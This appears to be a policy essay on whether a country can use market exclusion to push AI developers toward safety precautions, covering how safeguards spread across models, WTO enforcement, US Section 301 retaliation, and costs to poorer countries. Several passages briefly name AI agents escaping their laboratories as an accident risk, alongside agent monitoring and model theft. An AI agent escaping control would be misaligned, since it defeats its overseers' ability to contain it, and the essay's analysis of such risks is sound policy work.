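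Developers make different versions of their products, mostly by changing what surrounds the model. Sacra reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same underlying model with different safeguards and different rules on who could use it. A country that objected only to a model's answers would probably get a local version with stricter filters. Changing the training run for one country's version alone is much more expensive.

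Officials would still need to know that the model answering users is the one they approved. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The company has no plans to deploy it.

### Which precautions would spread to other models

Better security would probably spread furthest to a developer's other models. A developer that protects the data centre where it trains a compliant model also protects the other models it keeps there, and running two security systems would be awkward. It can also use monitoring software on agents built on any model, although staff still have to read the alerts.

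Testing during training spreads less easily to models meant for other markets, because each new run needs its own tests and is delayed by them. A developer could skip the tests for any model it does not intend to offer in the importing country, much as a steelmaker can send only its cleaner steel to Europe.

Security and monitoring requirements spread most easily. This helps the country's legal defence, because such requirements are hard to justify unless they change what happens in foreign laboratories.

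### Developers the rule cannot move

Chinese and American developers have home markets big enough that they can ignore most foreign ones. Open-weight developers may have even less to lose. Sacra notes that independent hosting companies run Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If a country excludes the model, those hosts bear some of the lost sales, so Moonshot has less reason to change how it trains.

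State and military projects have no customers in the importing country, so trade restrictions cannot influence them directly. Even the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose does not cover them.

Laboratories that keep their strongest models for internal use would be harder to influence through market exclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, a model that speeds up research could be worth more to Anthropic than sales in any one foreign country, and the company would resist a rule that slowed this work.

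But such a laboratory still needs revenue. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and leases at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within a year of September 2026. A company with bills of that size cannot easily give up its European customers. A large market could therefore influence how the company handles internal models, if the rule covers them.

### If only some of the leading developers comply

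Defenders of the rule can reply that it does not have to influence every developer, because only a few companies train the most capable models. If four developers each contribute a quarter of the danger, and the rule leads two of them to halve the danger they contribute, the total falls by 25%.

This reasoning works best for accidents, because each laboratory whose agents escape adds its own risk. It works less well for theft. A thief who would accept any powerful model will steal the worst-guarded one, so securing two of four laboratories may achieve little.

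The 25% estimate is also probably too high, because the developers most willing to comply were likely already fairly careful. If the precautions slow these developers down, customers may move to careless rivals. A two-week delay probably would not cause that, but a large slowdown in research might. Partial compliance seems worth having if the precautions take little time and money.

### Why a WTO ruling may go unenforced

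A government whose developers lose access can complain to the WTO. Members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the losing side can appeal before adoption, and members then can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body has finished with the appeal.

The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and according to EEAS, the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision at both the panel and appeal levels since 11 December 2019. If either side appeals a panel report, members therefore never adopt it, and the winner never receives permission to retaliate.

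On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations beyond those in the WTO agreements. The United States says it has identified 56 examples of this between 2000 and 2019.

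The EU, China, Japan and Brazil take part in the substitute arbitration system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, but the United States does not. An importing country that had joined could therefore stall a case brought by the United States, but would face an enforceable result in one brought by China.

Stalling has risks. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate when an opponent blocks a dispute by appealing to the empty tribunal. An unadopted report can also help in negotiations. For example, China and Türkiye have asked other members to postpone considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while the two countries look for a settlement.

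### American retaliation

The United States can respond to a foreign rule without a WTO ruling. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows its trade representative to investigate another country's practices and impose duties if those practices unreasonably burden American commerce. In November 2026, the representative's office made such findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026).

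A trade dispute with the United States can be expensive, as Brazil's case shows. The United States has added a 25% duty on Brazilian products after a Section 301 investigation that began in July 2025 and covered digital trade, electronic payments, illegal deforestation and other matters. It has added a further 12.5% duty after another Section 301 investigation, which concerned allegations about forced labour. Some products are exempt from each duty.

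Consultations between Brazil and the United States failed on 25 September, and Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States objected, which it may do once, and said the investigations addressed longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies. Even if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and keep the duties in place, so the WTO's weakness also protects the country that retaliates.

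The forced labour duty is awkward for an American government that objects to foreign rules on production methods. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), apparently connected with the same investigation, describes forced labour as universally condemned under international law. Yet the duty applies to Brazilian goods generally, whether or not they were made with forced labour. *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) explains that American lawmakers have also proposed their own carbon tariffs. An importing country could point to these examples in negotiations, but they would not stop a tariff.

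The United States has put pressure on the EU over both its digital and its climate rules. In July 2026 President Trump said the United States would investigate European trade practices because of fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In August the American ambassador called CBAM protectionist, and the Commission answered that it applies equally to all countries on the basis of emissions (S&P Global, *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim*, 2026). Within days, the United States threatened action unless the EU reined in its environmental and human rights rules (Wälde, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*, 2026).

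The American inquiry into CBAM followed in October. Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports that the inquiry is examining whether the charge, and proposals to extend it to more goods, harm American producers. The inquiry began as a request for public comments, which imposes nothing by itself, but the comments could supply evidence for a later Section 301 case. Euronews reports that the United States already considers the charge discriminatory.

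A small country would have much more at stake in such a dispute than the developer. If it exports $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, a 25% duty would come to $5 billion a year at that volume of trade, though in practice trade would shrink and American buyers would bear some of the cost. The developer in the earlier example risked at most $200 million in profit by leaving a country that provided 1% of its revenue.

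The United States can also cut off the supply of models, as it briefly did in June 2026 with export controls on Anthropic. GovAI thinks that American security concerns may now limit European access to models more than European regulation does.

### What users and companies would lose

If a developer stays out of a country's market, residents lose a product that people elsewhere can use. Past delays in Europe were mostly tolerable. The EU's longest wait for the top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Programmers in the EU could use the model from the start. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, told CEPA, a think tank, that she could accept waiting up to half a year for technology that does good.

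Excluding a model permanently would do far more harm than delaying it briefly. The harm could include reduced safety, since some of the newest models are good at finding flaws in software. A country that refused such a model might leave its hospitals and banks less protected against attackers who used it elsewhere. While examining the developer's evidence, officials could let security teams use the model under supervision, but this exception should apply to domestic and foreign developers alike.

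Technology companies also complain that European rules are vague and burdensome, and some of these complaints have merit. Fortune (2025) reports that a draft of the EU's code of practice would have required developers to state how many parameters a model activates when it answers, which is hard to connect to any particular danger. European AI companies objected to the draft, as did Google and Meta, so the criticism did not come only from foreign firms trying to avoid regulation.

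The best answer to this complaint is a narrow rule that explains what each piece of evidence is for. Clear guidance may also have helped reduce the delays that GovAI recorded. Companies argue more persuasively that careful developers will lose ground to careless ones. Inside the importing country, careful developers gain ground because the rule removes careless competitors, but the gain is worthwhile only if the market is large.

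### Costs to poorer countries

Governments of poorer countries can object that they would pay for precautions they had no part in choosing. If a developer complies everywhere, its higher costs and later releases affect customers everywhere. In the worked example, both effects are modest. Prices would rise by only about 1% even if the developer passed on the full $400 million, and customers would wait two weeks longer. In return, people in poorer countries would also face less danger from stolen models and escaped agents.

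The burden would be heavier for companies that build products on other developers' models, like the Indian translation company in the earlier example. A list of approved models would help them only if it included models they could afford.

If a poorer country adopted the example rule on its own, developers could leave its market without losing much revenue, and the country would be exposed to tariffs like those Brazil now faces. It would have more to gain from joining a group that includes a large market, especially if richer members paid for testing facilities and training, as richer countries did for equipment under the ozone treaty. No AI coalition has set up a comparable fund, and until one does, poorer governments have good reason to doubt promises of help.
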